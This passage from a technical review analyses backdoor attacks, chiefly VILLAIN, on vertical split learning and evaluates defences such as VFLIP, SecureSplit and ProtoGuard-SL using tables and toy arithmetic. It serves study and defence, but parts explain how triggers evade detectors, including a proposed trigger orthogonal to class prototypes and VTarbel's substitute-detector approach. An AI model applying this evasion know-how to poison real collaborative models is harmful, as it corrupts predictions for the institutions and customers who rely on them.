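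| Defence | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | CINIC-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% / 84% | 92% / 97% | 73% / 65% | 77% / 71% |
| Trimmed mean | 57% / 83% | 72% / 91% | 49% / 55% | 57% / 54% |
| Multi-Krum | 48% / 77% | 59% / 87% | 45% / 49% | 49% / 47% |
| HDBSCAN | 55% / 82% | 74% / 92% | 63% / 65% | 70% / 71% |
| Added noise | 57% / 83% | 72% / 96% | 61% / 63% | 57% / 68% |
| Pruning | 67% / 80% | 75% / 94% | 62% / 60% | 64% / 70% |
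| Adversarial neuron pruning | 48% / 82% | 62% / 95% | 58% / 64% | 52% / 65% |

Dou and colleagues report 84% main accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is surprisingly high for small fully connected bottom models. Bai and colleagues used VGG16, a much larger network designed for images, and reached 70.61% with four participants. It is therefore safer to compare the table's rows with each other than with results from other papers.

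A **trimmed mean** discards the highest and lowest values of each coordinate, so it only helps if the manipulated values are extreme. In the toy example, trimming 5% from each end would remove 10% of the clean values and only about 12.7% of the shifted ones.

The method is also poorly suited to split learning. In horizontal federated learning, the server needs only an average, which it can compute without the extreme values. In split learning, the top model has to train on individual embeddings, so whatever the server discards is lost training data. Dou and colleagues don't explain whether the method removes only the extreme value or the whole embedding that contains it. Either could explain why main accuracy on ImageNette fell from 71% to 54%.

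**Multi-Krum** is a version of Krum that keeps several embeddings instead of one. It relies on clean embeddings lying close together and poisoned ones being isolated. In the toy example, a clean and a poisoned embedding are typically 11.5 apart, compared with 11.3 for two clean ones. Distances vary by about 1 from pair to pair, which hides this difference. Two poisoned embeddings are also only 11.3 apart, because both contain the same trigger, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

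Multi-Krum removes unusual customers, most of them honest. It had the lowest ASR in every column of the table (tied with adversarial neuron pruning on CIFAR-10), but it lowered main accuracy by 7 to 24 points.

**HDBSCAN** is a clustering algorithm that looks for crowded regions separated by sparse ones. It can detect poisoned embeddings only if they form their own cluster or fall outside the main ones. In the toy example, the centres of the clean and poisoned groups are 2.26 apart, while a typical embedding lies about 8 from its group's centre, so there is no sparse region between the groups. Shui and colleagues found a similar overlap when they plotted real embeddings under VILLAIN. The poisoned ones deviated slightly from the rest of their class, but not enough to separate them.

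HDBSCAN lowered the ASR of the attack by He and colleagues on CIFAR-10 only from 72% to 69%, though it should do better here because the attack replaces the client's embedding with the same vector every time. A likely reason is that Dou and colleagues clustered the joined embeddings, where only the malicious client's quarter is identical in every poisoned sample and the other three quarters vary. Clustering each client's embeddings separately would probably have exposed the repetition.

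VILLAIN also repeats embeddings, but only while it is inferring labels. Bai and colleagues considered a server that looks for near-duplicates. Some pairs of honest embeddings were already less than 0.01 apart, so the server couldn't set a high distance threshold without flagging honest embeddings. The attacker could evade a low threshold by adding a little noise to each substitute. With this noise, label inference accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 90% to 96% and ASR was 92% to 98%.

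All six general-purpose defences did worse when Dou and colleagues used eight clients, three of them malicious. VILLAIN's ASR on CIFAR-10 was 97% without a defence and at least 82% with any one of them.

Dou and colleagues also tried the defences in U-shaped split learning, where clients hold different samples with the same features and their embeddings are easier to compare. HDBSCAN cut ASR on CIFAR-10 from 94% to 39%, a much larger reduction than in the vertical setting. But easier comparison can't be the whole explanation, because these tests used a different attack, and pruning did about as well (38%) without comparing embeddings.

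### Adding noise

The server can add random noise to every embedding, without detecting which ones were altered, to try to destroy the trigger while preserving the information that the model needs. This can work against a trigger that depends on exact values. But VILLAIN's trigger is a small shift in many coordinates, and independent noise partly averages out when the top model combines them.

If the server in the toy example adds noise with variance 1, as large as the natural variation, the standard deviation of the weighted sum rises from 1 to 1.41. The trigger's effect then falls from 2.26 standard deviations to 1.6, which the top model can still use. The noise also hides the ordinary differences between classes, which are often less consistent than a trigger that the attacker adds in nearly the same form every time.

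Bai and colleagues tried five noise levels and found that main accuracy fell faster than ASR. This defence did better in later tests. On CIFAR-10, Dou and colleagues cut VILLAIN's ASR from 76% to 57% and lost only one point of main accuracy. Shui and colleagues cut it from 92% to 77% at a poisoning rate of 5%, but lost six points. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers in street photographs, they cut it only from 95% to 91%.

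Both groups call the method differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any single record can affect the result. The guarantee is weaker for larger sets of records, so it gives less protection against an attacker who puts the same trigger on hundreds of embeddings.

The server can also add noise to the gradients it sends back, to stop the attacker from inferring labels. The table shows the results when Bai and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10. A smaller privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ means more noise.

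| $\varepsilon$ | Label inference accuracy | Main accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96.43% | 75.83% |
| 5 | 91.16% | 64.09% |
| 1 | 68.41% | 53.79% |
| 0.5 | 20.94% | 26.47% |

Noise strong enough to hide the labels left the model nearly useless. Even 68% accuracy in inferring labels may be enough for an attacker, as it was when Bai and colleagues paired Fu and colleagues' passive method with VILLAIN's trigger. Sending only the largest entries of each gradient didn't help much either. When the server kept the largest half, label inference accuracy was 86.72%, and main-task accuracy fell from 77.05% to 66.41%.

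In *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested gradient noise on five datasets whose features already come from separate sources. They averaged the results over nine attacks, including VILLAIN, and over every possible target class, so a trigger that does nothing has an average ASR of exactly $1/C$ on a dataset with $C$ classes.

NUS-WIDE has two classes, so even a useless trigger has an ASR of 50%. Gradient noise cut the average ASR there from 82.80% to 54.42%, while the main-task score fell only from 78.08% to 75.93%. That score is macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives each class equal weight. This simple, general-purpose method nearly removed the attacks on NUS-WIDE, although Zhao and colleagues are right that no defence does well across datasets.

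The same noise was far more harmful on PTB-XL, a dataset of heart recordings with five classes. ASR fell from 49.48% to 24.44%, but the main-task score also fell, from 41.86% to 14.24%. Zhao and colleagues point out that gradients differ in size between datasets, so a noise level that suits one can be too weak or too strong for another. A server that doesn't know whether it is under attack can't measure ASR, so it can't use ASR to choose the noise level.

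### Pruning the top model

Pruning is meant to repair a backdoored model by removing some of its neurons or weights. It usually targets neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, on the assumption that the backdoor uses parts of the network that the model's normal task doesn't need.

VILLAIN gives little reason to expect such a separation. Its trigger changes coordinates that vary a lot between customers, and the top model probably uses many of them for its ordinary predictions. The poisoned samples also keep their true label, so the neurons that respond to the trigger may be the same ones that recognise the target class.

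Bai and colleagues found that ASR stayed high after moderate pruning. Heavier pruning lowered it but also damaged the model. Dou and colleagues removed the largest weights in each layer instead of inactive neurons, so their pruning result (an ASR of 67% on CIFAR-10) is weak evidence about the usual method. With a poisoning rate of 3%, ASR under their version exceeded 95%.

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) makes small changes to the trained weights to find the most sensitive ones, then sets those to zero. It assumes that a backdoor reacts more strongly to such changes than normal behaviour does. In Bai and colleagues' tests on MNIST, CINIC-10 and Give-Me-Some-Credit, ANP lowered main accuracy but hardly affected the attack. On the other three datasets, attack success rate and main accuracy fell together.

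Later results for ANP were better. On CIFAR-10, Dou and colleagues used it to cut VILLAIN's ASR from 76% to 48%, losing two points of main accuracy, and Shui and colleagues cut it from 92% to 66%, losing three. In one case, ANP was also effective against BadVFL, which puts its trigger in the raw data. Dou and colleagues reduced that attack's ASR on MNIST from 70% to 17% with no loss of main accuracy. Of the six general-purpose defences they tested, ANP had perhaps the best balance between protection and lost accuracy, but it still left VILLAIN with a serious backdoor that worked about half the time.

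### Reconstructing the trigger

Another defence searches the trained model for a trigger. For each class, the server computes the smallest change that would move clean samples into that class. A backdoor should make this change unusually small for the target class, because the trigger gives samples a shortcut into that class.

Bai and colleagues applied a method of this kind to the top model and reported that VILLAIN always stayed below the detection threshold. They don't name the method or give any scores, so this is the weakest evidence from their tests.

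A plausible reason for the failure is that the change needed to move an embedding from one ordinary class to another can be as small as the trigger. In photographs, turning a dog into a cat normally means changing most of the picture, while a trigger might be a small square, so the difference is easy to detect. But suppose the centres of two classes are 4 apart in the insurer's coordinates, with the model's boundary halfway between them. A change of 2 then takes a typical sample to the boundary without any backdoor. The toy trigger has a length of 2.26, so the target class wouldn't look unusual.

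### Filtering samples by their loss

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) isolates the training samples with the lowest loss, then trains the model to unlearn what they have in common. This relies on the assumption that a network learns a simple trigger faster than it learns the real features of a class.

Against VILLAIN on CIFAR-10, ABL's detection accuracy was only about 4%, and the attack success rate was still between 92.46% and 99.72%, depending on trigger size. If detection accuracy means the share of isolated samples that were poisoned, ABL did better than the 1% expected from random selection at this poisoning rate, but most of the samples it isolated were clean.

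Bai and colleagues explain that ABL expects poisoned samples to have a lower loss, whereas VILLAIN makes them "more learnable". This explanation is hard to follow because a sample that is easier to learn should have a lower loss and be easier for ABL to find.

A better explanation may be that poisoned samples and many clean samples both have a low loss. VILLAIN starts poisoning after some normal training, when the model already predicts many customers correctly. The attacker also selects samples the model already predicts well, because the limit $\mu$ in its label inference excludes those with large gradients. Their loss is low before the attack, and it stays low afterwards because they keep their true labels and the bank's half of each joined vector is unaltered.

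### Smoothing and flipping

Bai and colleagues designed one defence specifically to blur an unknown embedding trigger. The server replaces each coordinate with a weighted average of itself and its two neighbours. At the strongest setting, the weights are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, so only a fifth of the original value remains in place. (The paper's text describes the scale the other way round, but a central weight of 1 leaves the embedding unchanged.)

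| Dataset | Main accuracy, no smoothing | Main accuracy, strongest | ASR, no smoothing | ASR, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.24% | 37.89% | 100.00% | 91.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.08% | 68.22% | 98.43% | 95.93% |
| ImageNette | 71.80% | 62.12% | 92.94% | 85.99% |
| CINIC-10 | 62.17% | 47.83% | 99.66% | 95.27% |
| Bank Marketing | 91.85% | 80.23% | 97.69% | 96.42% |
| Give-Me-Some-Credit | 77.84% | 46.96% | 100.00% | 100.00% |

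On every dataset, smoothing did more harm to the model than to the attack. Smoothing works on photographs because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so the subject stays recognisable. But neighbouring coordinates in an embedding may be unrelated, and averaging them can lose information the model needs.

The arithmetic also explains why the trigger survives. VILLAIN's pattern repeats two positive values and two negative ones. Take a coordinate with a shift of +0.4 whose neighbours have shifts of +0.4 and −0.4. After smoothing, its shift is

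$$0.4(0.4) + 0.2(0.4) + 0.4(-0.4) = 0.08,$$

a fifth of what it was. If the trigger covers the whole embedding, every shift shrinks by the same factor, except at the two ends. But the natural variation along this pattern also shrinks to a fifth, because the server smooths everything. The trigger therefore stands out from the natural variation exactly as much as before, and a top model that trains on smoothed embeddings can learn larger weights to compensate.

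Flipping, in which the server swaps the left and right parts of the attacker's embedding, was no better on most datasets. With a trigger covering all 64 coordinates on CIFAR-10, ASR was 87.44% and main accuracy was only 51.27%. If the server swaps two halves of 32 coordinates, such a trigger stays the same because its pattern repeats every four coordinates. The rest of the embedding does change, which hurts ordinary predictions.

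Bank Marketing was an exception that Bai and colleagues don't discuss. ASR with the full-length trigger dropped to 64.40%, while main accuracy was 92.73%, as good as without the defence. A server could get some protection there, though the attack would still succeed on nearly two in three triggered samples.

Zhao and colleagues tried two other ways to process embeddings. On NUS-WIDE, normalising the embeddings brought the average ASR down to 54.02%, about the same as with gradient noise. On Vehicle, a dataset with three classes, it made almost no difference (73.68% before and 73.75% after). Embedding dropout, which blanks out random coordinates, left ASR within about five points of the undefended figure on all five datasets.

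### Poison concentrated in one class

The tests that compare customers treat all of them as one group, but nearly all of VILLAIN's poisoned embeddings are in the target class. If the attacker poisons a share $r$ of all embeddings and the target class makes up a share $s$ of the data, about $r/s$ of the embeddings in that class are poisoned.

For example, if 10,000 samples are split evenly into ten classes and the altered embeddings are all in one class, a poisoning rate of 1% affects 100 of that class's 1,000 embeddings, or 10%.

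Suppose a test flags half of the poisoned embeddings and 1.2% of the clean ones. Over the whole dataset, it flags about 50 poisoned embeddings and 119 clean ones, so most of the flags are false. The target class has 50 flagged poisoned embeddings and 11 flagged clean ones, while each of the other nine classes has about 12 flags in total. The server can therefore see which class is unusual and be fairly confident about the samples it removes.

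Such a test has to find the trigger's direction first, which is also easier within a class. In the toy example, clean embeddings have a variance of 1 in every direction. The poison raises the variance along the trigger's direction to 1.46 in the target class, but only to 1.05 in the whole dataset. By a standard result on random matrices, an excess in one unknown direction stands out from chance only if it is larger than about $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates and $n$ the number of samples. This limit is 0.25 for the class and 0.08 for the dataset, so the poison stands out in the class, where the excess is 0.46, but not in the whole dataset, where it is 0.05.

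The server has a further advantage with real data. VILLAIN scales its trigger to the spread of each coordinate over all samples, and part of this spread comes from differences between classes. If these differences account for three quarters of the variance, the standard deviation within one class is half the overall standard deviation, so a shift of 0.4 overall standard deviations equals 0.8 within-class standard deviations. The AUROC of the simple length test then rises from 0.62 to about 0.87, provided that the server measures length from the centre of the class.

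Shui and colleagues' results support this reasoning. Their defence, ProtoGuard-SL, compares embeddings within each class. When they removed this step, VILLAIN's ASR on CIFAR-10 rose from 6% to 23%.

Testing by class adds least when the attacker targets the largest class, because the altered embeddings make up a smaller share of it. If 90% of the insurer's customers repaid their loans and the attacker targets "will repay", poisoning 1% of all embeddings alters only 1.1% of that class. Zhao and colleagues found that almost all attacks on Satellite, a dataset with four unequal classes, worked best when they targeted the largest class.

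Very high poisoning rates create the opposite problem. Dou and colleagues raised the rate to 10% of all embeddings. On CIFAR-10, this would cover the entire target class if the attacker inferred the labels perfectly, so a test for unusual members of the class would have no clean embeddings for comparison. Shui and colleagues used a rate of 5%, which would poison half of the class if their figure also counts all embeddings. The class median would then no longer be a reliable guide to what a clean embedding looks like.

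### Where real embeddings differ from the toy example

Coordinates in a real embedding are correlated, which can make a small trigger easier to detect. Suppose two coordinates each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.95. If the attacker adds 0.4 to one and subtracts 0.4 from the other, their difference changes by 0.8, which is 2.5 times its normal standard deviation of 0.32. If the coordinates were independent, the same change would be only 0.57 standard deviations. A server that learns these correlations can therefore detect a trigger that looks normal in each coordinate alone. If both shifts had the same sign, however, the correlation would make them harder to detect.

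The distribution of embeddings also changes during training, unlike in the toy example. If a server collects embeddings over many rounds, they will vary because of ordinary training as well as poisoning. If it uses only a recent batch, it has fewer samples from each class.

The toy example fails most clearly on Dou and colleagues' tests, which used a trigger magnitude of 4 instead of 0.4. There, such a trigger would triple the average squared length of the joined embedding, from 256 to 768, while clean embeddings would rarely exceed 330, so any distance test would catch it. But when Dou and colleagues kept only the half of the embeddings closest to the median, VILLAIN's ASR was still 61%. With a wider radius, it was 67%. Perhaps a few highly variable directions dominate the distances between real embeddings, or the trigger's magnitude isn't measured in standard deviations. The paper doesn't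 include enough detail about the scale to tell.

Zhao and colleagues reached the opposite result with an even simpler test, which looks only at the largest absolute value in an embedding. Its AUROC was close to 1 for attacks with a high ASR and about 0.6 to 0.7 for those with an ASR below 20%. Using class labels added little, since the results with and without them had a correlation of up to 0.98. This makes sense for triggers that produce extreme values, which stand out in any group, but labels should matter more when the values are less extreme.

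But their result doesn't show that the test would catch a working VILLAIN trigger. In their common setup, VILLAIN's ASR on CIFAR-10 was 9.99%, the level of a trigger with no effect. The setup used embeddings of 512 coordinates, and its network and training algorithm differed from those in the original paper. Other attacks did work on CIFAR-10, including the one by He and colleagues, which reached 88.04%. Zhao and colleagues found that its poisoned embeddings had extreme values. The attack limits these values to the largest size seen among clean embeddings, but a value at that limit is already rare.

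## Detectors built for embeddings

A server in vertical split learning sees every client's embedding of the same customer and holds the customer's label. Most general-purpose defences ignore this information. VFLIP relies on agreement between the clients' embeddings, and ProtoGuard-SL relies on the labels. SecureSplit changes the geometry of the embeddings and then looks for outliers, without using agreement or labels.

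SecureSplit and ProtoGuard-SL discard suspicious embeddings during training, so the top model never learns the trigger. VFLIP lets the top model learn the trigger, then cleans the embeddings at prediction time.

The table shows how each defence did against VILLAIN on CIFAR-10, with one malicious client among four. The rows come from more than one paper, so only rows from the same paper can be compared fairly.

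| Tests by | Defence | ASR, no defence | ASR, defended | Main accuracy, no defence | Main accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VFLIP* | VFLIP | 86.96% | 3.19% | 76.84% | 75.22% |
| Dou and colleagues | VFLIP | 76% | 17% | 84% | 76% |
| Dou and colleagues | SecureSplit | 76% | 6% | 84% | 85% |
| Shui and colleagues | VFLIP | 92% | 35% | 80% | 65% |
| Shui and colleagues | ProtoGuard-SL | 92% | 6% | 80% | 83% |

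VFLIP did much worse in its competitors' tests than in its own. The difference in bottom models doesn't explain the gap. The original tests used VGG19, while both later papers used small fully connected models in the tests compared here. When Shui and colleagues switched to VGG19, VFLIP still left an ASR of 27% and cut main accuracy from 83% to 68%.

### VFLIP: predicting one client's embedding from another's

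VFLIP uses a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in hidden parts of its input. It works as follows:

1. After training, the server takes the embeddings from the last epoch and trains the autoencoder on two tasks. In one, it reconstructs a client's embedding from those of all the other clients. In the other, it reconstructs the embedding from that of a single other client.
2. At prediction time, the server reconstructs each client's embedding $e_i$ from each other client's $e_j$ and measures the error, $s_{j\to i} = \|\hat{e}_{j\to i} - e_i\|_2$.
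3. It counts a vote against client $i$ whenever $s_{j\to i} > \mu_i + \rho\,\sigma_i$, where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of client $i$'s errors on the training embeddings. On CIFAR-10, $\rho$ is 2.
4. It removes $e_i$ if client $i$ has more than $N/2$ votes, where $N$ is the number of clients.
5. The autoencoder reconstructs all the embeddings from those that remain, and the top model makes its prediction from the reconstructions.

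The method exploits a weakness of clean-label attacks. During training, the insurer has to put its trigger on customers who repaid, but at prediction time it puts the trigger on a defaulter. The bank's embedding still describes a defaulter, so the autoencoder predicts a trigger-free insurer embedding typical of defaulters, which doesn't match the insurer's actual embedding.

How much voting contributes to detection depends on the size of the trigger. In the toy example with 64 coordinates, suppose the autoencoder can predict half of each coordinate's variance. The squared error for a clean embedding then averages 32, and VILLAIN's default trigger adds 5.12. Only about one triggered embedding in seven would cross the threshold. *VFLIP* tested a trigger magnitude of 3 on three quarters of the coordinates, which would add 432, far more than needed to cross the threshold.

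VFLIP also worked against triggers with a magnitude below 2, which the paper attributes to the reconstruction in step 5. This is plausible because the top model never receives the embedding the insurer sent, even if that embedding gets no votes against it.

### When VFLIP can't vote

A client can receive at most $N-1$ votes. With two clients, the maximum is one, but removal requires more than one, so step 4 can never remove anything and only the reconstruction is left. VILLAIN also has the most control in two-party training.

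With four clients, removing one requires votes from all three of the others. With eight clients, removal takes five votes, so if three clients are malicious, removing one of them will probably require a vote from every honest client. The other two malicious clients' embeddings are unlikely to produce votes for removal, because the three clients' triggers appeared together in training and each one predicts the others.

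VFLIP nevertheless did well in that setting. Against three attackers who knew the labels, it cut VILLAIN's ASR on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 5.68%, while main accuracy fell from 71.58% to 68.44%. Its worst result against VILLAIN was on Bank Marketing, where ASR was still 17.12%.

Dou and colleagues blame false positives for VFLIP's loss of accuracy in their tests, but the voting rule makes this doubtful. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an honest embedding exceeds the threshold about 2.3% of the time. With four clients, removing an embedding takes three such votes against the same client, so at most about 9% of clean samples would lose any embedding. Even if every one of those predictions were wrong, main accuracy would drop by at most about 9 points, while Shui and colleagues measured a drop of 15.

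A more likely cause is step 5, which replaces every embedding with an approximation even when there is no attack. The autoencoder may also reconstruct test embeddings less accurately than the training embeddings used to set the thresholds.

Single-client reconstruction is the more useful of the two training tasks. On ImageNette, training on it alone gave a main accuracy of 71.01% and an ASR of 3.77%, compared with 71.32% and 2.68% for the full method. An autoencoder trained only to reconstruct one embedding from all the others left main accuracy at 25.05%. The voting step relies on single-client reconstruction, so a network never trained on it will probably produce poor scores.

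For every prediction, VFLIP requires the server to run the autoencoder once on each client's embedding and once more for the repair, which makes five runs for four clients.

*VFLIP* also describes an attacker who knows the defence. In the last epoch, this attacker adds the trigger to some samples outside the target class, so that the autoencoder learns the trigger as a normal feature of other classes too. The server still labels those samples correctly, which weakens the top model's association between the trigger and the target class. As the attacker poisoned more of these samples, ASR rose slightly against VFLIP but fell sharply on an undefended model.

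This is a dilemma for attackers who depend on one fixed trigger, but the test doesn't cover attackers who design a trigger to survive reconstruction.

### SecureSplit: compress, expand, draw a ball

SecureSplit runs in every training round on the joined embeddings $E_1, \dots, E_m$. It has six steps:

1. Compress each embedding to two numbers: $U = \mathrm{UMAP}(E)$.
2. Expand the result to the original number of coordinates with a polynomial kernel transformation: $H = \mathrm{PKT}(U)$.
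3. Find the centre, $\Lambda = \mathrm{Median}(H_1, \dots, H_m)$, taking the median of each coordinate separately.
4. Find the smallest radius $R$ for which at least half of the expanded embeddings satisfy $\|H_k - \Lambda\|_2 \le R$.
5. Enlarge the radius:
$$R_{\text{adp}} = \left(1 + \frac{1}{\alpha + \sigma}\right) R,$$
where $\sigma$ is the variance of the expanded embeddings and $\alpha$ is 1.5 by default.
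6. Keep sample $k$ if $\|H_k - \Lambda\|_2 \le R_{\text{adp}}$, and discard it otherwise.

UMAP is an algorithm for plotting high-dimensional data in two dimensions. It is designed to keep each point near its original neighbours, but it doesn't preserve long distances faithfully. This makes it suitable for detecting a small trigger, which may make poisoned embeddings slightly closer to each other than to clean ones without moving them far.

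The expansion adds products and powers of the two map coordinates. Dou and colleagues tested each stage by drawing the ball at different points in the process. The table gives VILLAIN's attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10, followed by main accuracy.

| Where the server draws the ball | Radius $R$ | Radius $R_{\text{adp}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 61% / 78% | 67% / 81% |
| After compression | 49% / 80% | 52% / 83% |
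| After compression and expansion | 4% / 82% | 6% / 85% |

Expansion makes by far the biggest difference. Enlarging the radius raises the attack success rate (ASR) by two points but also raises main accuracy by three. When Dou and colleagues replaced the ball with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, ASR was 19%.

It is unclear why expansion helps so much. The expanded vectors add no information to the two map coordinates, but they change which points are far apart. Suppose clean points lie between 0.9 and 1.1 on one axis and poisoned ones lie near 2. The gap between the groups' centers is 1, five times the clean spread of 0.2. After squaring, the clean points lie between 0.81 and 1.21 and the poisoned ones near 4, so the gap is about 7.5 times the spread. But if the poisoned points had been near 0, squaring would have cut the ratio from 5 to about 2.5.

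UMAP is designed only to preserve which points are neighbours, so the position of its map relative to zero has no meaning. Expansion should therefore help in some runs and hurt in others, but Dou and colleagues report that it increased the separation under all five attacks they tried. Their reference for this step doesn't explain the discrepancy, because it is a physics review of the kernel polynomial method, a technique for computing the spectra of large matrices.

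The choice of expansion seems to matter less than having one. ASR was 12% with a radial basis function, another common kernel, and 9% with a generic feature expansion. Replacing UMAP weakened the detector more. ASR was 25% with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance, and 17% to 19% with two other compression methods.

The rule for enlarging the radius also depends on the units. If the variance $\sigma$ is 0.5, the radius grows by half. Multiplying every coordinate by 10 doesn't change the shape of the data, but it raises the variance to 50, and the radius grows by only 2%. SecureSplit would then discard almost half of the samples in every round.

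Unequal classes could be a worse problem. SecureSplit doesn't use the labels, and all four of its test datasets have ten classes of roughly equal size. Suppose 90% of customers in the loan example repaid. The median and most of the ball would lie among them. If UMAP put the defaulters on a separate part of the map, the server might discard nearly all of them, and the model would be trained on very few of the customers it is most important to recognise.

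### An adaptive attack that changes only the trigger's size

Dou and colleagues designed an attack against SecureSplit and gave the attacker the median $\Lambda$ and the radius $R_{\text{adp}}$. For each embedding, the attacker runs a binary search for the largest trigger magnitude that satisfies $\|H_k - \Lambda\|_2 \le R_{\text{adp}}$. Starting from a maximum of 4, it tries 2, then 3 if the embedding passes or 1 if it fails, and keeps halving the interval until it is very small.

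With four clients on CIFAR-10, SecureSplit reduced the attack success rate from 79% without a defence to 8%. With eight clients, three of them malicious, it reduced the rate from 97% to 14%.

These results are odd. The search only accepts magnitudes that meet the filter's own condition, so every embedding this attacker sends should pass. A low ASR should therefore mean that any trigger small enough to pass is too weak to plant a backdoor, not that SecureSplit caught the altered embeddings. But then the attack should also have been weak on the undefended model, and it wasn't.

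The attacker may have used unrestricted magnitudes when there was no defence. Alternatively, its values for the median and radius may no longer have applied when the server ran UMAP on the real batch, in which case SecureSplit did filter out some of the embeddings. The paper doesn't specify which explanation is correct.

The search also assumes that a larger trigger always lands further from the median, which UMAP does not guarantee. A magnitude of 2 might fail while 3 passes, and the attacker would miss this because it stops searching above 2 once 2 fails.

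The test's larger gap is that the attacker never changes the trigger's direction. If two coordinates each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.95, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.32 and their sum has one of 1.97. A filter that tolerates one standard deviation would let the attacker change the sum about six times as much as the difference. An attacker who can only shrink a pattern that happens to change the difference will conclude that the filter is strict.

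A better-hidden direction might make a worse trigger, since the top model also has to distinguish it from natural variation. Only an experiment that optimises the direction could test this. The 8% figure therefore supports only the conclusion that an attacker can't defeat SecureSplit by scaling VILLAIN-style triggers up or down with this search. It is weak evidence about an attacker who redesigns the pattern.

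### ProtoGuard-SL: similarity to every class

ProtoGuard-SL also filters the joined embeddings during training, but it uses their labels. For each class $c$ and sample $k$ with label $y_k$, the server does the following:

1. Compute a prototype for each class, the coordinate-wise median of its embeddings: $p_c = \mathrm{Median}\{E_k : y_k = c\}$.
2. Describe each embedding by its cosine similarity to every prototype: $v_k = [\cos(E_k, p_1), \dots, \cos(E_k, p_{|C|})]$, where $|C|$ is the number of classes.
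3. Find the typical description for each class: $\mu_c = \mathrm{Median}\{v_k : y_k = c\}$.
4. Score each embedding by its distance from the typical description of its own class: $s_k = \|v_k - \mu_{y_k}\|_2$.
5. Convert the score to a rank within the class:
$$p_k = \frac{|\{s \in S_c : s \ge s_k\}| + 1}{|S_c| + 1},$$
where $S_c$ contains the scores of all the samples in class $c$.
6. Keep the sample if $p_k > \alpha$, with $\alpha = 0.5$ by default.

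Similarity to other classes is useful because cosine similarity is almost flat near its maximum, so a small shift hardly changes an embedding's similarity to its own class but can change its similarity to another class a lot. For example, suppose the prototype for "repaid" is $[3, 1]$ and the one for "defaulted" is $[1, 3]$. A customer whose embedding is exactly at the "repaid" prototype has a similarity of 1.00 to "repaid" and 0.60 to "defaulted". If the insurer adds a trigger of $[+0.4, -0.4]$, these become 0.99 and 0.48.

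The ablations on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. VILLAIN's ASR rose from 6% to 36% when Shui and colleagues left out the relation to all the classes, to 41% when they left out the similarity representation altogether, and to 23% when they left out the comparison within each class. The within-class comparison therefore matters, but less than the other two components.

The description also discards much of the information in an embedding, reducing perhaps 256 coordinates to ten similarities, or to two on Bank Marketing. A trigger orthogonal to every prototype changes the similarities only by lengthening the embedding. For an embedding of length 16, the toy trigger of length 2.26 would lower each similarity by about 1%.

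An attacker could build such a trigger without seeing anyone else's embeddings. Because the server takes the median of each coordinate separately, the attacker's part of each prototype is the median of its own embeddings in that class. It would need a few labelled samples from every class to estimate these medians. With ten classes and 64 coordinates of its own, it would still have 54 independent directions to choose from.

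Nobody seems to have tried this against ProtoGuard-SL. Shui and colleagues compared defences against VILLAIN, BadVFL and the attack by He and colleagues, which all predate ProtoGuard-SL and were not designed to evade it.

### Discarding half of every class

In a class with 1,000 samples and no tied scores, the largest score has a $p_k$ of 2/1001, the next has 3/1001, and so on up to 1 for the smallest. With the default threshold, the server keeps the 501 samples with $p_k > 0.5$ and discards the other 499, whether the attacker has altered half of the class or none of it.

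The table compares the share that each threshold keeps, calculated from the formula, with the results for VILLAIN on CIFAR-10.

| $\alpha$ | Share of each class kept | Main accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 80% | 92% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 74% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 83% | 6% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 82% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 57% | 9% |

The sudden fall in ASR between 0.3 and 0.5 makes sense if the 5% poisoning rate in these tests is a share of all embeddings, so that about half of the target class carries the trigger. A filter that discards 30% of the class must leave at least 200 of the 500 altered embeddings, while one that discards 50% could remove nearly all of them. If the rate were a share of the target class alone, only 50 embeddings would be altered, and discarding 299 samples should have been enough to remove them.

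On this reading, the default happens to suit the poisoning rate in the experiments. A server that doesn't know the rate couldn't choose the threshold this way. The class median would also be unreliable with so much poison. The defence might still work, though, if errors in the attacker's label inference kept the altered share somewhat below half and the two groups were well separated.

The rise in main accuracy is harder to explain, because discarding half of the training data would normally lower it. It rose from 80% to 83%, and under the attack by He and colleagues it rose from 77% to 85%.

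Part of the rise may occur because the baseline is a model under attack, and removing the attack could restore some lost accuracy. VILLAIN usually reduces accuracy very little, though, so this probably doesn't explain the whole rise. The training data may also contain many near-repeats. SecureSplit with the smaller radius kept only about half of the samples, and its main accuracy was 82%, two points below the undefended model. The embeddings also change during training, so a sample that the server discards in one round may pass in another.

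None of this explains the result at 0.3, where the server kept more data than at 0.5 but main accuracy was 9 points lower, and lower than with no defence. The cause might be random variation between runs, or the software might not discard exactly what the formula implies. Training with the filter on and no attacker would show how much the filter itself reduces accuracy, but the main comparison by Shui and colleagues has no such run, and all the SecureSplit tests also include an attack.

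Average accuracy could also hide harm to some people. ProtoGuard-SL discards the samples least typical of their class. In a loan model, these would include customers who repaid despite an unusual history, so the model would have fewer chances to learn about people like them.

### Attacks that begin after training

As designed, SecureSplit and ProtoGuard-SL do not run at prediction time, so neither would filter out a misleading embedding that a client sends to a clean top model. VFLIP does check embeddings at that stage, so an attacker would have to evade it.

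*VTarbel* (2025) attacks vertical federated systems of that kind. The malicious party first submits a small set of samples and records the labels the system predicts. It uses this data to train substitutes for the detector and the joint model. It then alters its later samples so that, based on the substitutes' outputs, they should produce the label it wants without being flagged.

VTarbel alters raw features, so it is not a representation-level attack. An insurer could apply the same idea by optimising its embedding directly, which should be easier because the change wouldn't have to pass through a bottom model. The attack depends on seeing predictions, so a server that keeps them private would make it harder.

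### SafeSplit: rolling back the server's layers

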